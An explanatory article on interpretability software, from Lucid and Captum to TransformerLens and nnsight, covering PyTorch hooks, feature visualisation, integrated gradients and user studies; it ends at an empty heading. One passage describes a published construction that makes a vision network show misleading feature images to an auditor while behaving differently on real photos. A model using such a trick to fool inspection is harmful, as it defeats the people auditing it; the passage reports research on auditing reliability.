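# Interpretability software from Lucid and Captum to TransformerLens, nnsight and pyvene

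## Attribution, intervention and the tools in order of release

Interpretability libraries are software for examining the inside of a neural network. A trained network produces answers by arithmetic on millions or billions of numbers, and looking at those numbers directly tells a person almost nothing about why the network gave a particular answer. Since 2018, researchers at Google, Facebook, Anthropic and several universities, as well as independent programmers, have published libraries that turn the numbers into pictures or scores, or change some of them while the network runs. The early libraries, Lucid and Captum, focused on image models and input scores. Later ones, including TransformerLens, pyvene and nnsight, give access to the internal values of language models. This history also raises the question of whether researchers ran the experiments that mattered most or the ones that the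 available software made easy.

### What happens when a network runs

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Most of these libraries run on the PyTorch framework, whose documentation chapter *Modules* (2026) starts with one such calculation, the linear layer, which multiplies the input by a table of weights and adds a bias. Several linear layers with a simple non-linear function between them, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, are enough to make a network. In PyTorch, any piece of a network is called a module. Modules can contain other modules, so the whole model and each layer in it are modules.

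The forward pass runs the network from input to output. Activations are the numbers the network computes at its internal points along the way, and they change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The backward pass runs from output to input and computes gradients. A gradient measures how fast one number changes when another changes slightly. For example, if the gradient of the output with respect to an activation is 3, then raising that activation by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but interpretability researchers mostly leave the weights unchanged and use gradients to study the network.

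Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In most models each layer makes its additions in two steps. First come the attention heads. A head at one position gives a weight to that position and to each earlier one, with the weights summing to one, and brings in information from the positions in proportion. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then works on each position separately. With r for the residual stream at one position, and leaving out the normalisation that rescales the vector before each reading:

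r_mid = r_in + head_1 + head_2 + … + head_n

r_out = r_mid + MLP(r_mid)

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small, which interpretability researchers often choose because it is small, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. A ten-token prompt gives 7,680 residual-stream numbers between one layer and the next. Each head and each MLP only adds to the stream, so a researcher can isolate or remove what any one of them added.

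### Three questions about a network

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, named two major threads in the study of neural networks: feature visualisation and attribution. They address different questions, and much of the later software is used to study a third, which is how intervening on a network's internal activations changes its output.

Feature visualisation is for the question "what does this unit respond to?" In its basic form the method begins with an image of random noise and changes the image in small steps so that the unit's activation rises. With x for the image, a for the activation and η for the size of a step, each step is

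x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

The outcome is an artificial picture that activates the unit strongly. No particular photograph comes into it.

Attribution starts from a particular example and is meant to identify, in the article's words, "what part of an example is responsible" for the network activating as it did. The simplest score for input number i is the gradient ∂y/∂x_i, where y is the output. The terms were not yet settled in 2017, and some authors had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution. Researchers have since applied the same scoring to components inside the network. *Captum* (2020), the paper on Facebook's library, covers scores for neurons and layers as well as for input features. Attribution here means any score for how much an input or an internal component contributed to an output.

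An intervention is a change that a researcher makes to an internal value to see what happens to the output. If a is the activation in the ordinary run and a′ is the value that replaces it, the effect on the output y is y(a′) − y(a). Measuring this effect requires running at least part of the network a second time.

The answers can differ, as in a made-up network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, that both compute ReLU(x₁). The output is h₁ − h₂ + x₂. For the input (3, 1), both hidden units have the value 3 and the output is 1.

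- Unit h₁ responds to x₁, and to nothing else.
- The gradient of the output with respect to x₁ is zero, because the two hidden units cancel. Attribution by gradient gives x₁ no credit at all.
- Setting h₁ to zero moves the output from 1 to −2.

The input scores and the intervention result are both correct, but either can mislead on its own. A researcher with only the input scores would conclude that nothing computed from x₁ affects the output, and one with only the intervention result might call h₁ an important unit without noticing that h₂ cancels its effect.

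Attribution and intervention overlap somewhat. Some of Captum's algorithms are perturbation-based, meaning they alter the input and compare outputs. Everything downstream of the altered input is still the network's own computation on some input. Changing an internal activation, however, can put the network into a state that no real input would produce, as the toy example does when it separates two units that always agree, and such results need more careful interpretation.

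Nearly all the later libraries support activation patching, an intervention in which a researcher replaces an activation in one run with the activation from a run on another input, and then measures the output. For example, a researcher might copy a single activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". If the model then completes the second prompt with "Paris", the copied activation carried information about which landmark its prompt named.

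### A hook in plain PyTorch

Reading or replacing an activation does not require a special library. PyTorch provides hooks, which are functions that it calls when a module runs and that can read or replace the module's input or output. The following code reads the output of the MLP in one layer of a transformer. The path to that module differs from model to model.

```python
saved = {}

def read_output(module, inputs, output):
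    saved["mlp"] = output.detach().clone()

handle = model.layers[5].mlp.register_forward_hook(read_output)  # register
logits = model(tokens)                                           # run and read
handle.remove()                                                  # remove
```

Registering the hook attaches `read_output` to the module and returns a handle. When the forward pass reaches the MLP, PyTorch computes the MLP's output and then calls `read_output` with the module, its inputs and its output. The function stores a copy of the output and returns nothing, so the forward pass continues unchanged. The last line uses the handle to detach the function.

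To replace the activation, the function returns a value:

```python
def zero_output(module, inputs, output):
    return torch.zeros_like(output)
```

PyTorch now passes zeros to the rest of the network instead of the MLP's output. For activation patching, the function would return a stored activation from another run.

This works because the programmer writes a PyTorch module's `forward()` method but runs the module by calling the module itself. *PyTorch hooks Part 2* explains that this outer call handles the hooks. Code that calls `forward()` directly skips them.

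The PyTorch documentation shows the whole cycle with a small linear layer and two hooks. A pre-hook adds 1 to the input before the layer runs, and a forward hook adds the layer's input to its output.

| Hooks on the layer | First row of the output |
|---|---|
| None | −0.5059, −0.8158, 0.2390 |
| Pre-hook | −0.5752, −0.7421, 0.4942 |
| Pre-hook and forward hook | −1.0980, 0.6396, 0.4666 |
| None, after removal | −0.5059, −0.8158, 0.2390 |

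Subtracting the second row from the third gives −0.5228, 1.3817 and −0.0276, which is the input after the pre-hook ran. Backward hooks can modify gradients in the same way. In the documentation's example, one such hook replaces every gradient that reaches the input with 42.

Plain hooks give access only to what enters or leaves a module, a limit that shaped several later designs. If the programmer wrote a step as an ordinary function call inside `forward()`, as the same documentation does with ReLU in one of its sample networks, that step has no module to attach a hook to. The researcher has to capture the value as it enters the next module, if there is one, or rewrite the model.

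People often forget the last step, removing the hook. A hook stays on its module across runs until something removes it. Suppose a researcher uses a hook to zero an MLP, records the output, and then runs the model again as an unmodified baseline but forgets to remove the hook. The MLP is zeroed in both runs, so the outputs are identical and she wrongly concludes that the MLP does not matter. PyTorch raises no error. Similarly, if a notebook cell registers a hook that adds a vector to the residual stream, running the cell twice registers two hooks, and the model adds the vector twice.

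Leftover hooks are a bigger problem during debugging. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* describes a common mistake in which a researcher fixes a hook and registers the corrected version without removing the broken one, so both run. TransformerLens therefore removes temporary hooks at the end of a run by default, except when backward hooks are in use, because these must stay in place until the backward pass finishes. PyTorch can also attach one hook to every module at once, but PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* describes this feature as intended only for debugging and profiling because it adds global state.

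### The tools from 2018 to 2026

Some of these tools have clearer release dates than others. Lucid's is exact, because *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced it on 6 March 2018, along with notebooks that reproduced the paper's figures in a browser. Captum is cited by its September 2020 paper, but Facebook (2021) says it open-sourced the library almost a year earlier, in mid-October 2019, at the PyTorch Developer Conference. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described Garçon on 22 December 2021 as infrastructure that Anthropic had built for its own research, so that date marks a public description and not a release.

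TransformerLens was originally called EasyTransformer, and its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* warns users with older code about breaking changes since the renaming. Johnson (2024), in *Penzai + Treescope*, dates TransformerLens to 2022 and both pyvene and nnsight to 2024. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents the nnsight library together with a remote service that runs large models for many users. Meyer, in *TransformerLens 2.0*, names Joseph Bloom as the maker of SAELens and sends users there for the sparse-autoencoder code that TransformerLens had just dropped. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. The newest entry is Larson's *TransformerLens 3.0*, dated 17 April 2026.

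Years marked "c." are approximate: they rest on general knowledge of the projects and not on a dated page from the makers.

| Date | Tool | Maker | Framework | Main operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Lucid | Google Brain | TensorFlow | Optimise an image to activate a chosen unit |
| October 2019 | Captum | Facebook AI | PyTorch | Score inputs, layers and neurons |
| December 2021 (described) | Garçon | Anthropic | Internal infrastructure | Read and edit activations of large models |
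| 2022 | EasyTransformer, later TransformerLens | Neel Nanda | PyTorch | Read and edit activations at named hook points |
| c. 2022 | baukit | David Bau | PyTorch | Read and edit the output of a named module |
| c. 2023 | Neuronpedia | Johnny Lin | Website | Browse and share features |
| 2024 | pyvene | Wu and colleagues | PyTorch | Run interventions from a written description |
| 2024 | nnsight | Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues | PyTorch | Write interventions in a tracing context, run locally or remotely |
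| c. 2024 | SAELens | Joseph Bloom | PyTorch | Train and load sparse autoencoders |
| c. 2025 | circuit-tracer | Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski | PyTorch | Map how features influence one another and the output |
| c. 2025 | nnterp | Clément Dumas | PyTorch, on top of nnsight | Use one set of module names across model families |
| April 2026 | TransformerLens 3.0 | Jonah Larson, Bryce Meyer and contributors | PyTorch | Add hook points to existing Hugging Face models |

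Lucid is the only entry that requires TensorFlow, Google's framework. The public libraries in the table from Captum onwards run on PyTorch, so they can all use hooks. Hugging Face, in the last row, is the company whose collection of model code most researchers use to load their models.

### Descent and resemblance

Release order alone does not show that one tool derives from another, but some developers have named the earlier work they drew on. Olah and Satyanarayan wrote that Lucid built on their earlier work on DeepDream, the 2015 program that filled photographs with dog faces and other hallucinated detail. In *Transformer Lens*, the introduction to the TransformerLens documentation, Nanda wrote that Garçon had heavily inspired the library's core features. He had worked on Anthropic's interpretability team and is an author of the Garçon description. He wrote his own library after leaving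 because the open-source tools frustrated him.

Resemblance is weaker evidence that one tool influenced another. Captum came after Lucid, and both compute gradients with respect to a network's input, but Facebook AI's *Open-sourcing Captum* lists three published attribution methods, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Conductance, and does not mention Lucid. Everyone who trains neural networks uses gradients, so two teams could arrive at them without looking at each other's code. Similarly, when two PyTorch libraries both let the user replace a layer's output, the most likely common source is PyTorch's own hooks.

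Nanda's acknowledgement concerns the core features of TransformerLens and is not evidence that everything else in the library came from Anthropic. Programmers also do not list everything that influenced them, so a missing credit does not prove that there was no influence.

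## Showing what a unit responds to with Lucid

Lucid is Google Brain's library for feature visualisation, in which a program optimises an image to activate a chosen unit. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert described the method in *Feature Visualization* and wrote most of the library. They worked mainly with InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The network applies each detector at every position in the image, and that detector's activations across all positions make up a channel. Most pictures in the article show what a whole channel responds to.

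### Choosing what to maximise

The user first chooses the objective, which is the number the optimiser changes the image to increase. It can be the activation of a single neuron (one channel at one position), the average activation of a channel, or the logit of an output class. Maximising the squares of a whole layer's activations gives images like DeepDream's. For output classes, the three researchers got better pictures from logits than from probabilities. A class's probability can rise because the scores of other classes fall, so the optimiser can increase it without drawing the class.

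A simpler approach is to search a dataset for the photographs that activate the unit most. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert preferred optimisation because a photograph contains both what causes the activation and things that merely appear alongside it. If every photograph that activates a unit shows a dog on grass, a researcher cannot tell whether the unit responds to the dog or to the grass. An optimised image should contain only what raises the activation. Other researchers later tested this argument in experiments with people.

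### From noise to a readable image

Plain gradient ascent produces an unreadable image full of fine, meaningless patterns that nevertheless activate the unit strongly. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network misclassify them. The article suggests that the patterns arise partly because many layers skip positions or keep only the largest value in each small patch. In the backward pass, these operations give some pixels larger gradients than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern, and gradient ascent adds that pattern to the image at every step.

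One remedy is to randomly shift, scale and rotate the image before each step, so that the optimiser raises the unit's average activation over many transformed copies. A fine pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect when the image moves by a pixel or two, while an ear or a wheel still activates the unit. For most of the article's pictures, each step padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 and cropped the padding. The optimisation ran for 2,560 steps.

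The other remedy is to change the parameterisation, meaning the set of numbers that the optimiser adjusts. Instead of pixel values, Lucid can adjust the strengths of waves of different spatial frequencies, which add up to the image. Let z be these numbers, A the fixed table that turns them into pixels, and g the gradient with respect to the pixels. Then

x = Az, and a step of η · Aᵀg in z changes the image by η · AAᵀg

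Natural images have much less energy in fine detail than in broad shapes, so A scales the high frequencies down. If it multiplies one frequency by 1/10, plain gradient ascent changes that part of the image 100 times more slowly. Another transformation removes the usual correlation between red, green and blue. Neither change moves the maxima of the objective, but both affect which maximum the optimiser reaches and how quickly. The three researchers could not determine whether the new parameterisation only speeds up the search or also steers it away from noise.

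Lucid's tutorial notebook prints the value of the objective after 512 steps, which allows a rough comparison. Each value comes from a single run.

| Channel in layer mixed4a | Setting | Objective after 512 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 476 | No transformations | 2,420 |
| 476 | Shifts of up to 2 pixels | 1,853 |
| 476 | Padding, shifts, scaling and rotation | 1,196 |
| 2 | Pixels | 809 |
| 2 | Frequencies and decorrelated colours | 1,191 |

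Transformations lower the activation because they rule out the noise that had raised it. Changing the parameterisation raises the activation because the optimiser gets further in the same number of steps. A high activation therefore doesn't indicate a good image, and a researcher who ranked images by activation would favour the noisy ones.

### Lucid's parts in one example

Lucid keeps these choices in separate modules. The model zoo supplies trained networks, and the other modules cover objectives, parameterisations, transformations and rendering. A notebook that Lucid's developers published with the article uses these modules to draw four images for channel 9 of layer mixed5a. The code below does the same with different variable names.

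```python
import lucid.modelzoo.vision_models as models
from lucid.optvis import objectives, param, render

model = models.InceptionV1()                         # model zoo
model.load_graphdef()

def four_images():                                   # parameterisation
    return param.image(128, batch=4)

unit = objectives.channel("mixed5a_pre_relu", 9)     # objective
similarity = objectives.diversity("mixed5a")

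render.render_vis(model, unit - 1e2 * similarity, four_images)
```

The function `four_images` defines four images, each 128 pixels square. The first objective is the activation of channel 9 before ReLU. Using the activation after ReLU would leave the optimiser with no gradient if the starting noise gave a negative value. The code sets no transformations, so Lucid applies its defaults. `render_vis` then runs the optimisation and displays the result.

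Without the diversity term, the four images could all come out much the same. To compare two of them, Lucid computes a table G for each image, with one entry for every pair of channels i and j in the layer:

G_ij = Σ over positions p of a_i(p) · a_j(p)

An entry in G is large when two channels are active in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, G shows which patterns occur together but not where. The diversity term is the cosine similarity between the images' G tables, summed over pairs of images, and the code subtracts it with a weight of 100. The four images then have to activate channel 9 in different ways, and in *Feature Visualization* they show several kinds of ball.

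Generating a diverse set of images can correct a wrong guess about what a unit responds to. A single image for channel 143 of mixed4a looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the diverse images have no eyes, which suggests that the channel responds to fur, and the photographs that activate it include a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. Channel 55 of mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars. The diversity term can also mislead, because it sometimes adds unrelated details to the images.

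### Joining feature images to attribution

A feature image shows what a unit responds to but not whether the unit mattered for a particular decision. For *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan and their co-authors combined the two kinds of information. They listed the active units of a layer for one photograph and put a feature image next to each, an arrangement they called a semantic dictionary. "Channel 538" became a picture of a floppy ear. They then scored each unit by its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to it:

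score_i = a_i · ∂y/∂a_i

In the toy network of the previous section, this gives h₁ a score of 3 and h₂ a score of −3, although x₁, the input to both, gets zero. Scores for hidden units can reveal opposing contributions that cancel at the input. For a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, a reader could see which detectors supported "Labrador retriever", which supported "tiger cat" and where in the picture each was active.

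A layer has hundreds of channels, too many to read through. The team therefore arranged a layer's activations for one photograph in a table, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximated the table as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers. This produced a few groups of channels that were active together. The groups fit only that photograph, so each new photograph needs its own.

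Olah, Satyanarayan and their co-authors acknowledged that some units respond to a mixture of things, which a single feature image can hide. They considered attribution between neighbouring layers sound because the step from one layer to the next is almost linear. For attribution across many layers, they acknowledged relying mainly on their own experience that scores for high-level units were more consistent than scores for inputs.

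Several later studies in Distill used the library. Lucid's README links to notebooks for *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, which tries other ways of representing the image being optimised, and for *Activation Atlas*, which arranges feature images of many averaged activations on a map. The 2020 Circuits articles, in which Olah and colleagues traced how units in InceptionV1 feed into one another, used Lucid's version of that network. KDnuggets' *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* (2020) also connects Lucid to OpenAI's Microscope website, but wrongly credits OpenAI with releasing the library.

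### Do the images help people?

For three years, the case for feature images rested mostly on how convincing they looked. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how well they helped people predict a channel's response. Participants saw two photographs and had to pick the one that activated a channel of InceptionV1 strongly; the other activated it weakly. In the main version, they also saw nine reference images that activated the channel strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activated it weakly on the other. The references were either feature images made with Lucid or photographs from the ImageNet dataset. The first experiment also included trials without references, in which participants did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

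| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with feature images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 participants | 9 strong, 9 weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 participants | 9 strong, 9 weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 participants | 1 strong | about 65% | 73% |

The feature images were informative, but ordinary photographs were more informative. In the first experiment, participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and lay people, or between channels chosen for their clear pictures and channels chosen at random. The second result counts against the suspicion that published feature images are selected to make the method look better than it is.

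The comparison favours photographs in one respect, because the reference photographs and the correct answer both came from the photographs that activated the channel most, so participants could look for similar images. Borowski and colleagues replied that the purpose is to explain how a network handles natural images. That is reasonable for many uses, but it doesn't settle the original argument that optimisation separates what causes a channel to activate from what only accompanies those causes.

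*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) tested that argument more directly. Participants had to predict how covering a patch of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time with feature images and 60% without any reference images. Feature images helped somewhat, but they did not have the substantial advantage over other kinds of visualisation that the causal argument predicts.

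Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended these results from one network to nine in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units, and photographs were more helpful than feature images in all nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. Researchers had tuned feature visualisation mainly on GoogLeNet, so poor settings may partly explain the weak results of feature images in the other networks. Poor settings cannot explain why photographs were also more helpful for GoogLeNet.

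### Whether the images reflect normal behaviour

An image can help people guess and still misrepresent the network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a network in which the two come apart completely. They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and trained a classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images produced during feature visualisation. With a large constant k, their circuit amounts to

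B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A behaves like the feather unit. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and the optimiser produces an image of a doughnut. Adding such circuits for every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could use this trick to deceive an auditor who relied on feature images, but the trick requires control of the network and provides little evidence about ordinary networks.

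Geirhos and colleagues compared how an ordinary network, InceptionV1, processes a photograph of a cat, for example, with how it processes the feature image for the class "cat". They set the similarity between two photographs of the same class at 1 and between photographs of different classes at 0. Through the first two thirds of the layers, feature images scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class, and similarity rose only in the last third. This is the more serious finding because nobody had tampered with the network. But it covers only last-layer units in one network, and some difference in the early layers is harmless if the feature images merely have unusual colours and textures.

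They also proved that a unit's highest and lowest points reveal little about its behaviour in between. For x between 0 and 1, the functions f(x) = x and h(x) = x¹⁰⁰ both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a perfect feature image would be identical for the two. Yet at x = 0.9, f gives 0.9 and h gives about 0.00003. The proof concerns what a method can guarantee for every possible function, and trained networks may be easier to predict than the worst case.

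In 2023, Geirhos and colleagues recommended using feature images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside photographs from the dataset. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had expressed a similar view in 2017, writing that they expected feature visualisation to need other tools beside it. Olah gave feedback on the 2023 paper, but that does not show that he agreed with it.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes earlier methods as poor at producing readable images for larger networks such as ResNets, and presents MACO as a remedy. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) also found that current methods often give unrecognisable pictures. Their method steers the optimisation towards the statistics that real images produce inside the network. That should reduce the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues measured, but a more natural picture may reflect those statistics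 more than what the unit responds to.

### TensorFlow 1 and the move to Lucent

Lucid requires TensorFlow 1, and its developers never added support for TensorFlow 2. The README includes a command that switches a browser notebook back to TensorFlow 1. According to the README, volunteers maintain the code and can give little technical help. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, dates the last change to February 2023 and lists the repository as archived. No one has published a reason why development ended, but moving the library to a new framework would have been a large job for volunteers.

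By then a PyTorch version, Lucent, existed. Lim Swee Kiat started it in May 2020, and its documentation credits Tom Lieberum with later development. The README describes the code as an adaptation of Lucid. Lucent keeps the module names `render`, `param`, `transform` and `objectives`, and its first example renders `"mixed4a:476"`, the same unit as the first example in Lucid's tutorial. PyTorch has no equivalent of TensorFlow 1's graph of named operations, so Lucent reads layers with hooks.

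Lucent has also had maintenance problems. A developer who copied the project to repair it wrote that the original seemed abandoned and no longer ran with the default libraries in Colab, Google's browser-based notebook service. According to Ecosyste.ms, the original received another change in March 2025. Researchers still use Lucent. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses it to draw images for directions in a network's activations that stand for concepts such as "car" or "horse". *SALVE* (2025) applies the same method to the features of a sparse autoencoder, penalizing large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels.

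### What later tools share with Lucid

Lucid's users select a layer by writing its name as text, and TransformerLens users select a hook point the same way. This is only a resemblance, since Nanda credited Anthropic's Garçon, not Lucid, for the core of TransformerLens. Lucid's objectives are objects that users can add, subtract and multiply by a number, as in the diversity example. Lucent, which has a documented link to Lucid, supports the same arithmetic.

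Olah and Satyanarayan released notebooks with Lucid that ran in the browser and needed no installation. Lucent's developers wrote that they offered Colab notebooks "in the spirit of Lucid". TransformerLens also has a demo notebook, but by 2022 such notebooks were common throughout machine learning.

Olah went on to lead interpretability research at Anthropic, and Lieberum later worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind. Ideas from Lucid could have reached the later tools through them, but only Lucent's developers have named Lucid as the source of their design.

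## Scoring inputs, layers and neurons with Captum

Lucid is for feature visualisation, while Captum is mainly for attribution. Other packages, such as DeepExplain, Alibi and InterpretML, had already collected attribution methods, but the *Captum* paper states that they had too little support for PyTorch models. Captum offers more than a dozen published methods through a common interface.

### What the user supplies

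Most Captum methods need a forward function, an input, a baseline and a target. The forward function is usually the model. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image, and the target is the output to explain, such as class 3. Captum returns one score for each element of the input, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gets 150,528 scores.

The following code scores the two inputs of a function that multiplies them.

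```python
import torch
from captum.attr import IntegratedGradients

def product(x):                        # forward function
    return x[:, 0] * x[:, 1]

x = torch.tensor([[2.0, 3.0]])         # input
zero = torch.tensor([[0.0, 0.0]])      # baseline

ig = IntegratedGradients(product)
scores, delta = ig.attribute(x, baselines=zero,
                             return_convergence_delta=True)
```

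The call needs no target because the function has only one output per example. It returns scores of 3 and 3. To try another method, the user replaces `IntegratedGradients` with another class and usually changes little else. Facebook AI said researchers could use this to compare a new algorithm with existing ones.

### Integrated gradients

Captum's name for the plain input gradient is saliency. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to show how it can fail. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output.

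Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. It then multiplies the average by the distance that each input moved:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of ½ × 2 = 1.

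For the product f = x₁·x₂ with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are (2α, 3α).

- The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, or 3α. Its average is 1.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 3.
- The gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁, or 2α. Its average is 1, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives 3.

The scores add up to 6, the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. Multiplying the gradient at the input by the input gives 3·2 = 6 and 2·3 = 6, which add up to twice the output. Scores can be negative. For ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) at (3, 1), Captum's *Integrated Gradients* tutorial obtains 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the output, 1.

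Captum approximates the integral with a weighted sum over 50 points by default. In the code, `delta` is the difference between the sum of the scores and the sum that completeness requires. If it is large, the user should increase the number of points. A small `delta` shows only that the approximation is accurate, because different scores can have the same sum. If the required sum is 6, for example, scores of 6 and 0 would add up correctly, and so would scores of 3 and 3.

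Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method with axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated the attribution method's errors from the network's. One axiom, sensitivity, rules out the failure in the first example. Another, implementation invariance, requires the same scores for any two networks that give the same output for every input. This second axiom is violated by DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass modified gradients back through the layers.

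Implementation invariance is a drawback for studying mechanisms. The toy network in the first section, with output h₁ − h₂ + x₂, always gives the same output as a network that returns x₂. Integrated gradients therefore gives x₁ a score of zero, as the plain gradient did, and does not reveal the two cancelling units.

Later researchers also found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness results, so its axioms allow more methods than it claimed. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four other sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. Users still have to decide whether those axioms suit their question.

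Captum's perturbation-based methods include feature ablation and Shapley value sampling. Feature ablation replaces one input with its baseline value and records how far the output falls. Shapley value sampling starts from the baseline, adds the real inputs one at a time in a random order, and averages each input's contribution over many orders. The table compares these methods on two functions, using a baseline of (0, 0) and exact rather than sampled Shapley values.

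| Method | x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 6, 6 | 1, 0 |
| Feature ablation | 6, 6 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley values | 3, 3 | ½, ½ |

For the minimum of x₁ and x₂, integrated gradients credits only x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input at every point along the line from the baseline. Shapley values divide the credit between the two inputs, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

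### How the baseline changes the scores

For the product function, the integral works out to

IG₁ = (x₁ − x′₁)(x₂ + x′₂)/2 and IG₂ = (x₂ − x′₂)(x₁ + x′₁)/2

With the input still at (2, 3), different baselines give these scores:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

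All four rows are correct. The baseline (0, 3) already contains the real value of x₂, so x₁ gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended choosing a baseline at which the output is near zero, but three of these baselines meet that condition and each divides the credit differently.

Captum uses a baseline of zero if the user doesn't provide one. Integrated gradients multiplies by x_i − x′_i, so any input that equals its baseline value scores zero, however the network uses it. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, even if the network recognises an object by its dark outline. Setting `multiply_by_inputs=False` removes the multiplication, but the scores then no longer add up to the change in output.

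### Scores inside the network

Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* divides attribution methods into three groups. Primary attribution scores each input by its contribution to the model's output. Layer attribution scores each neuron in a chosen layer by its contribution to the model's output. Neuron attribution scores each input by its contribution to the activation of one chosen neuron. Here a neuron is any single number in a layer's input or output.

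A common layer method is conductance, which follows integrated gradients through a hidden neuron h:

Cond(h) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h · ∂h/∂x_i dα

In the toy network, with a baseline of zero, conductance gives h₁ and h₂ the same opposing scores as activation times gradient did.

*Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, Captum's introduction on the Python Package Index, applies both kinds of score to a network with three inputs and a hidden layer of three neurons. For the first example, integrated gradients gives the inputs scores of −0.59, −1.55 and −1.01, and conductance gives the hidden neurons scores of 0, 0 and −3.09. All three inputs lower the output, entirely through the third neuron. The two sets of scores should have the same sum, but the sums differ by 0.06 because both methods are approximate.

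The introduction then passes `neuron_selector=1` and describes the result as scores for the first neuron. But Python counts from zero, and the printed scores match the network's second neuron. The code runs without an error, so a user who copies the example can easily study the wrong neuron. Selecting several neurons at once can also mislead users, because a slice produces scores for the neurons' sum rather than for each neuron, as Captum's *Neuron Attribution* points out.

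Captum's layer methods include activation times gradient, the score that Olah and Satyanarayan had paired with Lucid's feature images. The formula is the same, but Captum traces it to different work. It presents its version as the hidden-layer counterpart of multiplying inputs by gradients, a method it credits to a 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues. Captum documents its sources unusually well, citing a paper for nearly every algorithm.

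### Memory and running time

Integrated gradients with 50 steps needs gradients at 50 versions of each input. By default, Captum runs all of them through the network at once, so eight images become a batch of 400. The argument `internal_batch_size` limits the batch size. If it is set to 40, Captum runs ten smaller batches one after another and adds up the results. The scores are the same apart from rounding, but this uses far less memory and in principle allows any number of steps.

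Perturbation methods can leave most of a GPU idle when they change one small input at a time. The `perturbations_per_eval` argument lets Captum process several altered copies in one batch. Captum can also divide the work between GPUs. In the developers' tests on one image with VGG19, an image classifier, integrated gradients with 2,990 steps took 41.6 seconds on one GPU and 15.1 seconds on eight. Feature ablation, a perturbation method, took 140.4 seconds on one GPU and 22.0 seconds on eight.

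### Infidelity and sensitivity

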